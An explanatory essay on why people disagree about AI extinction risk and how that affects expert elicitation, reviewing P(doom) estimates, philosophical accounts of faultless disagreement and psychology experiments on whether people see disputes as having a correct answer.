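# Whether people see disagreement about AI risk as error or as legitimate difference, and what this does to expert elicitation

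## What does it mean to call a disagreement an error or a legitimate difference?

Researchers, executives and members of the public disagree about how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is. Among specialists, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, thinks it is effectively zero (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). People in the field informally use "P(doom)" for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, though they differ on what counts as comparable.

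Someone who hears both figures may conclude that at least one of the two men is mistaken, that the question has no single right answer, or that both men hold a reasonable view given how thin the evidence is. Her reaction could affect how she treats people who disagree with her, and perhaps also the number she gives when a researcher asks for her own estimate. An effect on her estimate would matter in practice, because estimates of AI risk depend so heavily on asking people.

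Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining judgements, usually probabilities, from experts where data are lacking. The organisers put carefully worded questions to a panel and then aggregate the answers, for example by taking a mean or a median. Other fields used the method long before AI risk did. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* describes it as one of the only options when policy cannot wait for conclusive evidence. AI risk is an extreme case. An insurer can check a model of flood risk against flood records, but, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out, the catastrophes that AI risk modellers worry about have not happened, and waiting for them to check the models would defeat the purpose. Tests of AI systems are a poor substitute because they measure capabilities rather than harm. Modellers therefore ask specialists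 for estimates. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives as examples how likely a safeguard is to fail and how likely an AI system is to develop a certain capability.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey used the Delphi method, in which panellists answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may revise their answers. One aim was to bring out genuine disagreement while reducing what the organisers call artificial disagreement, where experts differ only because somebody misunderstood a definition or had not thought the matter through. That aim is sensible, but "genuine disagreement" is still a broad category.

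### Five kinds of claim

An opinion about AI risk usually combines several claims. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests on a long-running interview podcast had argued about AI, and sorted the premises into five kinds. The table gives an example of each. The factual claim and the forecast come from their analysis of Yampolskiy, and the causal claim comes from their analysis of LeCun. According to the paper, both men share the evaluative judgement. The definition is invented.

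| Kind of claim | What it asserts | Example from AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Something is or was the case | Nobody has ever kept a complex software system free of bugs indefinitely |
| Forecast | Something will happen | AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves |
| Causal | One thing produces, prevents or changes another | A personal AI assistant blocks manipulative messages from other AIs, much as a spam filter does |
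| Definition | What a word covers | "Catastrophe" includes a peaceful and permanent transfer of control to AI |
| Evaluative judgement | Something is good, bad, acceptable or worth a cost | Human extinction is unacceptable |

Claims are sorted this way because different things would settle them. More data can clear up a dispute about facts. Evidence bears on forecasts as it accumulates, and research can test a causal claim before the outcome of any forecast built on it is known. Evidence and research don't help much with definitions or values, for which Koçak and colleagues suggest translation, reframing or negotiation.

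In practice, a single argument often combines these kinds. LeCun's conclusion that the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable depends partly on a forecast that people will have AI assistants at least as clever as any AI trying to manipulate them, partly on the causal claim about filtering, and partly on a reading of history in which countermeasures have followed each technological breakthrough. A critic could reject any one of these and accept the rest. In the same analysis, speakers left about 40% of the definitional premises and 42.5% of the evaluative ones implicit, compared with under a tenth of the factual ones. These shares are rough because they depend on what the language models judged a speaker to be assuming, but they suggest that definitions and values are the easiest parts of an argument to miss.

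It is also sometimes unclear which kind a disagreement belongs to. Yampolskiy claims that controlling a superintelligence forever is like building a perpetual safety machine, and Koçak and colleagues classify this claim as definitional. An opponent might fairly reply that it is not a definition, and that the two sides are arguing about whether such control resembles a perpetual motion machine.

### Truth, knowledge and fault

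People who call a view about AI risk "wrong" may be conflating three questions: whether there is a correct answer, whether anyone can know it now, and whether a person who gets it wrong was unreasonable.

In the National Humanities Center's *Do People Actually Believe in Objective Moral Truths?*, the philosopher Joshua Knobe describes two disagreements, one about whether 7,497 is a prime number and the other about whether caterpillars are tasty. The first question has one answer, which anyone can find in a few seconds: the digits add up to 27, so the number is divisible by 9 and is not prime. The second may have no single answer, since caterpillars may simply be tasty for some people and not for others.

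The claim that AI will cause human extinction before 2100 is like the prime number example in that the event will either happen or not, whatever anyone thinks or prefers. But nobody can look up or work out the answer today. So a person can be sure that a question has a correct answer and equally sure that no living expert knows it.

Whether someone is at fault for a belief is a separate question from whether the belief is correct. Suppose an engineer studies everything available in 2026, gives extinction a 1% chance, and the catastrophe then happens. That alone does not show that she reasoned badly, since unlikely things do happen and the best available evidence can mislead. Someone who said 90% because a film had frightened him reasoned badly even if the catastrophe happens. People can also be at fault on questions that may have no correct answer, such as how much risk is acceptable. A man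 who calls any extinction risk above 1% unacceptable, and then defends a project that he himself thinks carries a 3% risk, has contradicted himself.

Extinction either will or will not happen, but it does not follow that a *probability* of extinction, such as 5%, can be correct or incorrect.

### What "both views are legitimate" can mean

A person who says that two opposing views on AI risk are both legitimate may mean that the question is one of taste or value. Philosophers call this kind of dispute faultless disagreement. Kölbel, in *Faultless disagreement*, defines it as a case where one thinker believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. His examples come mostly from taste, where he thinks the intuition that neither side is mistaken is strongest.

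The two conditions for faultless disagreement seem to exclude each other. In ordinary logic, caterpillars are either tasty or not, so either the person who denies that they are tasty or the person who affirms it believes something false, and that looks very much like a mistake. The philosopher Wright reports that most theorists have come to reject faultless disagreement as incoherent. He names two exceptions, which are relativists, who think they can make straightforward sense of it, and his own earlier proposal to stabilise the idea by revising classical logic.

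A less drastic option is to change what "mistake" means. *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement* (Hu, 2020) defends an account on which, in at least some of these cases, one party does believe something false, and the disagreement is faultless only in the sense that each party has followed the norms for forming beliefs. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* (2013) argues similarly that even a moral realist, who holds that moral questions have true answers, can accept faultless moral disagreement if "faultless" describes how people came to their beliefs. The epistemic account seems to fit forecasts about AI better, since it does not require anyone to say that extinction could be true for Yampolskiy and false for LeCun.

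Calling both views in a disagreement legitimate can mean that the evidence permits both. For example, two careful people might weigh the same facts about AI differently and put the risk at 3% and 30%, with neither breaking any rule of good reasoning. Philosophers call the view that this can happen permissivism. It doesn't imply that AI risk is a matter of taste, because a permissivist can still hold that the future will go only one way.

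People may also call both views legitimate because the two parties mean different things. Philosophers call these merely verbal disputes. Cohnitz and Marques explain in *Disagreements* that such a dispute appears to be about something other than language, but a difference over language causes it without the parties noticing. A neutral vocabulary will often end the dispute, but not always, because the parties sometimes lack the words they would need to avoid the ambiguity.

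### A worked example

Three invented respondents show how easily a single number can hide the kind of disagreement behind it. Each assigns probabilities to two mutually exclusive outcomes: human extinction caused by AI, and a peaceful handover in which AI systems permanently take over running the world while humans live on. Each then reports a P(doom), which is the total probability of the outcomes that person counts as catastrophes.

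| Respondent | Extinction | Peaceful handover | Counts the handover as a catastrophe? | Reported P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2% | 10% | Yes | 12% |
| Ben | 2% | 10% | No | 2% |
| Carl | 0.5% | 1.5% | Yes | 2% |

Ana's figure is six times Ben's, and a journalist would probably call her the pessimist of the two. Yet they make the same forecasts. If a perfectly reliable oracle told them tomorrow which outcome was coming, neither would have any reason to concede to the other. What separates them is a definition or a value, and a little questioning could show which. Ask them to drop the word "catastrophe" and talk only about extinction and handover. If they then find that they feel the same way about a handover, the dispute was verbal. If Ana thinks a handover would be a terrible loss and Ben thinks it would be fine, they have an evaluative disagreement that no choice of words will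 remove. (There is a further possibility, that Ben is relaxed about a handover because he expects the AI systems to treat people well and Ana does not, in which case a forecast was hiding inside the apparent difference in values.)

Ana and Carl also report 12% and 2%, the same gap as between Ana and Ben. But Ana and Carl share a definition and differ in what they expect to happen, so evidence about how AI systems behave could in principle bring them closer. Ben and Carl both report 2%, even though Ben thinks a handover is more than six times as likely as Carl does.

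The same problem arises with real estimates. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* sets out several estimates by Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, including a 22% chance of an AI takeover, a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI being built, and a 46% chance that humanity has by then irreversibly messed up its future in some way. Any of the three could be reported as his P(doom). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives 46% for him in a list that goes up to Yampolskiy's 99.9%, then warns that many experts give no time frame and that "doom" may mean human extinction, existential catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. A reader could easily mistake the gap between two people's numbers on such a list for disagreement about the same forecast, when part of it comes from their forecasting different things.

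The meaning of "catastrophe" also varies. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, California's Senate Bill 53 sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The panel that Saeri and colleagues convened used a threshold of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparably large harm to things like democratic norms. Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level within five years. Saeri and colleagues also cite an earlier tournament in which forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. These estimates concern different events, so they don't necessarily conflict.

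Stating a threshold does not remove the problem entirely. Saeri and colleagues concede that the levels on their scale may not match across types of harm, and that experts may have concentrated on whichever type was easiest to quantify. The problem was worse for their item on the welfare of AI systems. The scale did not treat AI systems as things that could suffer harm, and the instructions told panellists to adapt the column on human and civil rights. Several panellists replied that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing rather than a judgement of how much the risk mattered.

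### Whether a question is objective, and whether people think it is

The kind of question AI risk actually poses can differ from the kind of question people take it to be. Psychologists study the latter as perceived objectivity, the degree to which a person thinks a question has an answer that is correct whatever anyone believes or prefers. A respondent may dismiss the chance of extinction as a matter of opinion, although extinction would be a plain fact. Another may treat "this risk is not worth taking" as simply right or wrong, without noticing that it involves a value judgement.

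Knobe's essay for the National Humanities Center separates the question of whether morality is objective from the question of whether people believe it is. Philosophers debating the first question have usually assumed, with little evidence, that ordinary people treat moral claims as objective. When researchers tested this, typically by describing two people who disagree and asking whether at least one of them must be wrong, they got mixed answers. Those answers are evidence about how people think of morality, which is what matters for understanding how they answer surveys. They do not show that morality is relative, just as unanimous belief in objective morality would not show that it is objective.

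In a comment on the essay, Kevin DeLapp worried that respondents who decline to call either side wrong may be expressing humility about what anyone can know, or reluctance to condemn, rather than a belief that there is no correct answer. The same worry applies to AI. Someone who says that Yampolskiy and LeCun could both be right might believe that the question has no correct answer, or that it has one but nobody will know it for decades, and it would be rude to call either man wrong in the meantime.

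## How do researchers find out whether people think a question has a right answer?

To find out whether people regard a moral claim as objective, Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, presented participants with a disagreement about the claim and asked whether anyone had to be mistaken. The test comes from philosophy. Someone who thinks a moral claim is objectively true should also think that, when two people disagree about it, at least one of them is mistaken. If they think neither need be mistaken, they are treating the claim more like a matter of taste. The researchers decided against asking directly whether the claim was objective because participants could understand that question in several ways, and the researchers wouldn't know which.

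Psychologists have used this method, called the disagreement task, mostly on moral claims, so any conclusions about AI risk drawn from it are inferences from another subject.

### How the task works

Goodwin and Darley first asked 50 Princeton undergraduates to rate their agreement with 26 statements on a six-point scale. Some statements were factual (Boston is further north than Los Angeles) and some ethical (robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is morally bad). Others concerned social conventions, such as not wearing pyjamas to a seminar, or tastes, such as whether Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton. The students also marked each statement as true, false, or an opinion.

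While the students did an unrelated task, the experimenter went through their answers and picked five statements that each student had clearly accepted or rejected. Two were ethical, and there was one of each other kind. The students then learned that somebody who had taken part earlier disagreed with them about each of the five. For each disagreement they chose one of four answers:

- the other person is surely mistaken
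- possibly neither of them is mistaken
- the participant may be the one who is mistaken
- something else

Goodwin and Darley combined this choice with the earlier rating to give a score from 1 to 3. Students scored 3 if they had called a statement true and said the other person was surely mistaken, and 1 if they had called it an opinion and thought that possibly neither was mistaken. Mixed answers scored 2. Some mixed answers make sense, since a student can think that a moral claim is true given her own values and that someone with different values makes no mistake in rejecting it. Others are harder to interpret, such as the 17 of 100 responses on ethical statements in which students called the statement an opinion but still said the other person was surely mistaken.

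Of the 50 responses on ethical statements that scored 3, only one came from a student who allowed that the mistake might be their own. That answer fits someone who is sure that a question has a correct answer but unsure of having found it. A high score therefore usually combines the belief that there is a correct answer with the belief that one knows it. On AI risk, many people may hold the first belief without the second.

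Students might also have used "true" to mean "I'm confident about this" and "opinion" to mean "I'm less sure". Goodwin and Darley therefore ran a second experiment, with 71 undergraduates and five students from Princeton's theological seminary, in which they asked whether there can be a correct answer about whether the statement is true. They kept the disagreement question the same.

Beebe used a simpler version in *How Different Kinds of Disagreement Impact Folk Metaethical Judgments*. (Metaethics asks what moral claims are and whether they can be true.) He asked 192 students at the University at Buffalo to suppose that someone disagreed with them about a claim, and to say whether both could be correct or at least one must be mistaken. Researchers count "at least one must be mistaken" as the objectivist answer. The table gives the results of both versions.

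| Kind of claim | Goodwin and Darley, first experiment (mean score, 1 to 3) | Goodwin and Darley, second experiment (mean score, 1 to 3) | Beebe (share of objectivist answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | 2.91 | 2.70 | 64% |
| Ethics | 2.56 | 2.60 | 34% |
| Social convention | 2.00 | 1.97 | Not asked |
| Taste | 1.34 | 1.43 | 10% |

The order is the same in each study, but the gap between moral and factual claims varies. The students in Goodwin and Darley's study treated moral claims almost like factual ones, and in the second experiment the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The students in Beebe's study gave the objectivist answer about half as often for moral claims as for factual ones.

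Beebe suspected this was because Goodwin and Darley had told students about supposedly real people who disagreed with them, whereas he had only asked his own participants to imagine someone who did. He tested this on 108 more students by replacing "someone" with a named student at their own university, such as Madeline B., a senior majoring in biology. Objectivist answers on moral claims rose from 34% to 43%, while answers on facts and tastes did not change significantly. Another likely reason is that Goodwin and Darley had picked statements each student felt strongly about. In both studies, people gave more objectivist answers about moral claims they held strongly.

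The averages also hide large differences between moral claims. In Goodwin and Darley's second experiment, 83% of participants said that there could be a correct answer about whether robbing a bank to pay for a holiday is bad, but only 17% said so about whether assisting a death is permissible. Only nine of the 76 participants gave the same answer for all eight ethical statements. Whether ordinary people are objectivists about morality therefore depends largely on the claim they are asked about. They probably don't treat all claims about AI alike either, since these range from how a system behaved in a test to whether a risk is worth taking.

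### Disagreement about plain facts

In more than a third of the answers Beebe collected about factual claims, participants said that both people in a disagreement could be correct. Some of these claims are easy to check, such as that New York City is further north than Los Angeles, while others are practically impossible to check, such as that there is an even number of stars in the universe, or that Julius Caesar did not drink wine on his 21st birthday. One side must be mistaken about each of these claims, even if nobody ever finds out which. So a researcher cannot safely conclude that a participant who says both people could be correct thinks the question has no correct answer.

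Beebe also ranked the factual claims by how often students gave the objectivist answer. The claim that frequent exercise usually helps people lose weight ranked lowest, followed by the claim that global warming is due primarily to human activity and then the claim about human evolution. The claims about the stars and about Caesar ranked above all three. Students were more willing to say that somebody must be mistaken about the number of stars than about the cause of global warming, on which scientists have collected a huge amount of evidence.

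The obvious difference is that people argue in public about global warming and evolution, and nobody argues about whether the number of stars is even. Across all the claims, Beebe found that students gave fewer objectivist answers when they thought that people in their society disagreed. (The claim about exercise may have come lowest for another reason. Exercise works better for some people than for others, so students may have thought that each side was right about somebody.)

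People publicly disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and nobody can check today whether it will. If Beebe's ordering also holds for this question, the public disagreement would do more than the lack of knowledge to make people say that both sides could be right. This is a guess, because the ordering comes from eight claims put to students at one university, and the claims differ in many other ways.

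### What people may mean by "both could be right"

Kevin DeLapp worries that people who decline to call either side wrong may be expressing humility or reluctance to condemn. They may also imagine that the two sides have different cases in mind. To check for this, Goodwin and Darley asked students to explain where they thought each disagreement came from. One student who had judged it wrong to open fire on a crowded street had pictured terrorists, and supposed that the other person had pictured police officers trying to catch a criminal. The researchers discarded seven of 102 responses for reasons like this.

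People may give fewer objectivist answers about a moral disagreement because they doubt that the two parties really disagree. In a well-known experiment by Sarkissian and colleagues, participants gave fewer objectivist answers when a classmate disagreed with a member of a very different culture, or with an extraterrestrial, than when both parties came from the participants' own culture. Sarkissian and colleagues concluded that thinking about radically different ways of life pushes people towards relativism, the view that a moral claim is true only relative to a culture or a set of standards. *Signaling (in)tolerance*, by Moss, Montealegre and colleagues, reports that later work by Sousa and colleagues casts serious doubt on this conclusion. Participants had assumed that the people from distant cultures did not fully understand the acts they were judging, and two people who understand an act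 differently are not really disagreeing about whether it is wrong.

The evidence is mixed on DeLapp's point about humility, that people say "both could be correct" because they are unsure. The link between strong agreement and objectivist answers fits this explanation. But Beebe's students were extremely unsure about the stars and about Caesar, and they still gave more objectivist answers there than on evolution. Heiphetz and Young (2016), in *Can only one person be right?*, also asked participants how certain they were of their own moral judgements, and certainty did not reliably predict whether they said that only one person could be right. Uncertainty is probably part of the explanation for some people and some claims, but it doesn't seem to be all of it.

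Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism*, review the problems with these measures more systematically. (This is the psychologist Jennifer Cole Wright, not the philosopher Wright who discusses faultless disagreement.) They argue that many studies may not have measured belief in objective morality at all. One of their objections is that people who reject objectivism can give the objectivist answer. Suppose a participant thinks an act is wrong whenever most people in her culture consider it wrong. If she and another student at the same university disagree about bank robbery, at most one of them can agree with most people in their shared culture. She should therefore say one of them is mistaken, and the researchers will count her as an objectivist.

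Asking participants whether a statement is true, false or an opinion has its own difficulties. A participant who marks "stem cell research is permissible" as true may only mean that she favours it. There is also no evidence that ordinary people talking about morality use "true" and "correct" to mean that a statement matches some fact. Pölzler and Wright add that some participants may have no view on whether morality is objective, since the question is abstract and most people have had little reason to consider it. These participants will still pick whichever answer sounds most reasonable.

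Accounts of the scoring also conflict. Pölzler and Wright write that Goodwin and Darley counted "you may be mistaken" as a sign of subjectivism, but Goodwin and Darley state in a footnote that they regard it as an objectivist answer. So few students chose this answer that its scoring hardly affects the results. It might matter more in a survey about AI, where admitting that one may be wrong is a more natural response.

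### Do two measures of the same belief agree?

Goodwin and Darley's score makes sense only if the disagreement question and the question about truth or opinion measure roughly the same thing. In *Exploring Metaethical Commitments*, Uttich, Tsai and Lombrozo checked this by asking 384 participants in the United States, recruited online, about slavery, votes for women and same-sex marriage.

For the disagreement question, participants imagined that a friend thought slavery, for example, was morally wrong, while Allison, an ordinary student from their town, thought it was not. They rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that at least one of the two must be wrong. In another version, the friend disagreed with Jessica, who lived in the United States in the eighteenth century, when most people accepted slavery. For the other measure, participants rated on a seven-point scale whether a statement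 such as "slavery is not morally wrong" was better described as an opinion or as something true or false.

The correlation between the two measures was only 0.271, which means that differences on one accounted for about 7% of the differences on the other. The wording of the scales is unlikely to be the main reason, because Uttich and colleagues used seven points for both and asked about the same practices. They suggest that the disagreement question may measure relativism, while the other may measure whether people think moral claims can be true or false at all.

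Changing the historical setting and the parties to the disagreement, by contrast, made little difference. Participants gave slightly more objectivist answers about Allison (4.84 on average) than about Jessica (4.62), and people who scored high on one tended to score high on the other (a correlation of 0.817). Changing the question substantially changed which people ranked as more objectivist.

Uttich and colleagues also ran a separate experiment with the original options of true, false and opinion. Participants called the moral claims opinions in 56% of their answers. This was probably not because they doubted that slavery was wrong, since participants in the main experiment gave an average of 6.70 out of 7 to the statement that its demise was a good thing. Evidently people can call a claim an opinion and still be sure of it. So a survey researcher who hears that the danger from AI is "a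 matter of opinion" should not assume that the respondent regards all opinions about it as equally good.

### Better measures and what they found

To try to repair the measures, some researchers briefly explain the philosophical positions to participants before asking anything, or check afterwards that they understood the question. Some ask participants to explain their answers in their own words. Others have replaced the disagreement question with direct descriptions of the positions. Pölzler and Wright, for instance, had participants choose between metaphors for morality, including ones in which people discover moral facts, God commands them, cultures or individuals invent them, or they are illusions.

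In one of their own studies with improved measures, Pölzler and Wright offered participants a wider range of alternatives to objectivism than earlier researchers had. These included the views that morality depends on what each individual believes, that all moral claims are false, and that moral sentences do not state facts. Participants gave non-objectivist answers 87% of the time to questions about morality in general and 92% of the time to questions about particular cases.

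That is far from the result of Goodwin and Darley's second experiment, in which 70% of responses on ethical statements had the highest objectivism score. Pölzler and Wright caution that their design may have inflated the non-objectivist share because it offered considerably more non-objectivist options than objectivist ones. Participants who had no firm view and chose almost at random would usually have picked a non-objectivist answer. The shares also depend on how the options are classified. Pölzler and Wright counted the view that God's commands make acts right or wrong as non-objectivist, although philosophers more often count it as objectivist. Counting it as objectivist lowers the shares to 77% and 88%, which are still large majorities.

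The finding that answers vary from one issue to another has held up. Wright and colleagues repeated Goodwin and Darley's questions but let participants decide which statements were moral. For the statements that most participants considered moral, the share of objectivist answers ranged from 5% to 85%. Pölzler and Wright consider the general pattern well replicated but doubt that the measures capture what they are supposed to. It therefore seems reasonable to put little weight on the overall percentage of objectivists in any study and more on comparisons in which researchers kept the question the same and changed one thing about the situation.

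### Consensus and controversy

Several such comparisons concern how many people agree. In a 2012 experiment described by Beebe, Goodwin and Darley gave students invented figures for how many others at their university shared their view on a moral statement. Students who were told that a majority agreed with them were more likely to think the statement had a correct answer than students who were told, about the same statement, that far fewer did.

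Beebe got a similar effect by changing the order of his questions. He had originally asked students the disagreement question first, and then how much disagreement there was in society. When he reversed the order for a new group of 195 students, objectivist answers on moral claims fell slightly, from 34% to 29%. Answers on facts and tastes did not change significantly.

Heiphetz and Young asked 84 children aged four to six and 49 adults about moral beliefs that nearly everyone shares and about controversial ones. The widely shared beliefs compared a good act with a bad one, such as sharing with someone and pulling their hair. The controversial beliefs compared two acts that other adults had rated as equally good or equally bad, such as stomping on someone's foot and hitting someone. The experimenter told the children that two people held opposite views and asked whether only one of them could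 be right or both could. The adults answered the same questions online.

Children and adults both said more often that only one person could be right when the belief was widely shared, and the difference was larger among adults. When two people disagreed about which of two kind acts was better, every adult said that both could be right. For every kind of claim except facts, children said more often than adults that only one person could be right. The two groups did not differ on facts. The pattern for the moral beliefs was the same in a second study, with 137 children and 119 adults.

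With these items, however, participants may have thought that each side was picturing a different case. If two acts are about equally bad, whether one is worse may depend on how hard somebody stomps or hits. Heiphetz and Young found the pattern again in a third study with other items, including whether it is acceptable to tell small lies to be kind. That makes it less likely that the close comparisons alone explain the result.

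One possible reason that agreement makes a question seem more objective is that people treat agreement as evidence. Moss and colleagues attribute this explanation to Ayars and Nichols, among others. If almost everyone who considers a question reaches the same answer, this may be because the question has a right answer. If people remain divided however long they argue, perhaps it doesn't. The inference has some basis, but it can go wrong because people can agree on a falsehood or, when the evidence is poor, disagree about a fact.

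A person who keeps hearing how much specialists disagree about the chance of AI catastrophe might easily conclude that the question has no right answer, when the better explanation is that nobody has enough evidence yet. None of the results above shows this directly. Reordering the questions in Beebe's study affected only moral claims, so people who think of AI catastrophe as a factual matter might not react to the dispute at all. But global warming and evolution ranked low among his factual claims, which suggests that they might.

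### Arguing to win and arguing to learn

The way people talk also affects their answers. In *The influence of social interaction on intuitions of objectivity and subjectivity*, Fisher, Knobe and colleagues recruited 130 people online and paired those who held opposite views on controversial topics. Each pair discussed three topics in a private chat room, for four minutes each. The researchers told some pairs that the exchange was highly competitive and that they should outperform the other person, and told other pairs that it was highly cooperative and that they should learn as much as they could.

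After each discussion, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that, given the opposite views people hold on the issue, at least one side must be wrong. Those who had argued to win averaged 4.24, and those who had argued to learn averaged 3.39. Another 100 people, who rated the topics without discussing them, averaged 4.44. The competitive group was close to this baseline, so cooperation apparently made people less objectivist. The comparison with the baseline is less secure than the one between the two kinds of discussion, because the baseline comes from a separate sample and nobody was measured both before and after a discussion.

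In a further experiment, 213 people wrote essays for a reader they expected to either compete or cooperate with, though no exchange took place. The competitive group again gave more objectivist answers (4.76 against 4.33). They were no more confident in their positions than the cooperative group, and independent raters judged their essays to be just as balanced, so stronger views do not explain the difference. Fisher and colleagues conclude that people's aim in an argument changes whether they think the issue has a correct answer.

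The direction of the effect is odd, because if there is no correct answer, it isn't clear what a person who argues to learn is trying to learn. Moss and colleagues point this out and suggest that people in a friendly exchange may instead want to show that they tolerate the other person's view.

If the effect extends to AI, a researcher surveyed about AI risk just after a combative public debate might answer the disagreement question differently from one surveyed just after a friendly workshop. But Fisher and colleagues asked people to outperform or learn from a stranger for only a few minutes, and experts who have argued about the same issue for years may be harder to influence.

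### What an answer tells other people

Moss and colleagues tested the idea that people signal whether they will tolerate disagreement when they say whether a moral question has a right answer. Saying that only one side can be correct would signal intolerance, and saying that both can be correct would signal tolerance. If so, participants might answer the disagreement task based partly on how they think their answers will make them look.

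In the first of five studies, 210 people in the United States read an answer supposedly given by a man called John in an earlier survey. Half read that when people disagree about a moral issue, there can be at most one correct answer. The rest read that each person can be correct according to their own moral standards. Participants rated the relativist John as more tolerant and empathic, thought he had a better moral character, and were keener to have someone like him as a colleague or friend.

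In the second study, 200 participants each judged both an objectivist and a relativist. They again rated the relativist more favorably on these traits. They also thought the objectivist took morality more seriously, a difference that had not reached statistical significance in the first study. Because participants might have assumed that the two were talking about only some moral issues, Moss and colleagues ran a supplementary study in which both explicitly said that their view applied to all of them. Even so, 42% of participants added a qualification of their own, believing that at least one of the two meant only some issues. The results held when those participants were excluded.

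In the third study, 440 participants judged people who were relativists or objectivists about particular moral issues and who either agreed or disagreed with them on those issues. Participants rated relativists as more tolerant in both cases. They rated relativists' moral character higher than objectivists' when the person disagreed with them, but lower when the person agreed. This would make sense if people want their opponents to leave them alone and their allies to stay committed.

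The fourth study tested whether people know this. Each of 352 participants first answered honestly whether both sides could be correct on one moral issue. They then answered again as if trying to look good to someone who agreed with them, and to someone who disagreed. Compared with their honest answers, participants said more often that both sides could be correct when trying to impress someone who disagreed, and less often when trying to impress someone who agreed. When asked what would matter more for looking good, 67% chose appearing tolerant over appearing committed to their values if the other person disagreed, compared with 21% if the other person agreed.

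In the fourth study, however, participants had been instructed to look good. In the fifth, Moss and colleagues told some of their 1,094 participants that a future participant who agreed or disagreed with them would see and evaluate their answers, and didn't tell a control group this. This made no detectable difference to the answers. Moss and colleagues suggest that the prospect of an anonymous stranger reading their answers may not have made participants care about their reputation, or that reputation may influence these judgements less than the strong effects in the earlier studies imply.

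The first four studies therefore show that a person's answer to the disagreement task affects what others think of them, and that people can adjust the answer to suit an audience, but not that people ordinarily do so. Fisher and colleagues' experiments are also some evidence against the idea that people adjust their answers on purpose. Cooperation lowered participants' ratings even though they sent the ratings privately to a moderator and the chat software made clear that the other person would not see them.

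Politeness may still matter when experts discuss AI. In Moss and colleagues' study, the audience was a stranger who would read one answer from an anonymous survey. An AI researcher who says on a podcast that her critics must be mistaken, or that both sides have a point, has colleagues, funders and possibly an employer listening. She has far more reason than the study's participants to think about how she sounds.

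### Claims about the future

None of Beebe's 24 claims is a forecast or states a probability, and Goodwin and Darley's factual statements include no forecasts. The claims about the stars and about Caesar are most like claims about AI catastrophe because nobody can look up the answers, but those answers are already fixed. Researchers would have to write new items to use the task on AI risk, and the wording that works for bank robbery may not work for an event decades away.

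Suppose one person says AI will cause human extinction before 2100, and another says it will not. Someone who thinks the question has a right answer might still say that neither of them is mistaken yet, because nothing has happened that could make either claim false. She would give the same answer as someone who thinks the subject is a matter of taste.

The difficulty gets worse if the two people give probabilities, say 3% and 30%. A participant asked whether at least one of them must be mistaken could take "mistaken" to mean wrong about whether the event will happen. But neither person has said whether it will, so she may take the word to mean that one of them reasoned badly from the evidence, or that one of their estimates differs from some true probability. Her answer could depend on which meaning she chose, and a researcher who recorded only the answer couldn't tell which it was.

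## How do people explain disagreement among experts and in society?

People who think one side in a dispute must be mistaken usually have some explanation for the mistake. In 1996, the psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward described the attitude behind these explanations, which they called naive realism. People assume they see things as they are, so they expect any reasonable person with the same information to agree with them. When someone disagrees, they conclude that this person lacks information, reasons badly, or is biased by ideology or self-interest.

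These explanations leave out the possibility that the other person is just as well informed and careful. A naive realist therefore tends to see disagreement as the other person's error. People may do this even about taste. In a 2021 experiment, Cheek, Blackman and Pronin found that people see the taste of those who disagree with them about the value of particular works of art as biased and wrong. This is hard to reconcile with the answers of Beebe's students, who said that somebody must be mistaken in only 10% of disagreements about taste. Perhaps people accept in general that taste has no right answer, but don't apply this when somebody disagrees with them about a particular work.

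Sometimes the other side does know less. A doctor who hears that a stranger disagrees with her about a vaccine has good reason to suspect that he has read fewer trials. Naive realism is a problem when people assume the other side knows less without checking.

Ross and Ward's account is about people who take a side, but many people encounter the AI risk debate as onlookers. They hear two experts contradict each other and have little means of checking what either says.

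### What onlookers blame

Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *Public perceptions of expert disagreement*, asked 342 US adults about 56 forecasts that experts might make. The forecasts covered health, politics, terrorism, climate change, economics, crime and the environment, with eight on each topic and none about AI. They ranged from the unemployment rate in six months to whether Miami would be entirely under water within 50 years.

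Each participant rated one forecast from each of the seven subjects. They said how often they thought experts disagreed about the causes of the event, how to forecast it and how to interpret the results. They also rated how complex and how random the processes behind the event were, and rated the experts on knowledge, competence, bias and willingness to admit uncertainty.

The researchers studied how participants explain expert disagreement without asking them directly. They averaged the ratings for each of the 56 forecasts and looked at which ratings predicted perceived disagreement. If people see the most disagreement on topics where they also consider the experts least competent, they may be blaming incompetence. This indirect method is useful because people asked directly may simply accept every reason they are offered. In an earlier survey by Johnson, 55% of respondents selected all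 three reasons listed (incompetence, self-interest and a lack of scientific knowledge).

Across the whole sample, 13 combinations of ratings predicted disagreement about equally well, so no explanation stood out. Dieckmann and colleagues found clearer patterns when they split the sample in half, once by scores on tests of numeracy and reasoning, and once by how much participants said they knew about the subject.

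| Group | What went with more perceived disagreement | Variation between forecasts explained |
|---|---|---|
| Higher test scores | More complexity, more randomness, more biased experts | 46% |
| Lower test scores | Less competent experts | 11% |
| More self-reported knowledge | More biased experts | 25% |
| Less self-reported knowledge | Less competent experts | 20% |

People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject mostly suspected that experts disagreed because of bias. The researchers had expected people who knew more to attribute disagreement to the world rather than to the experts. Only people with high test scores also linked disagreement to complexity and randomness, and test scores were unrelated to self-reported knowledge.

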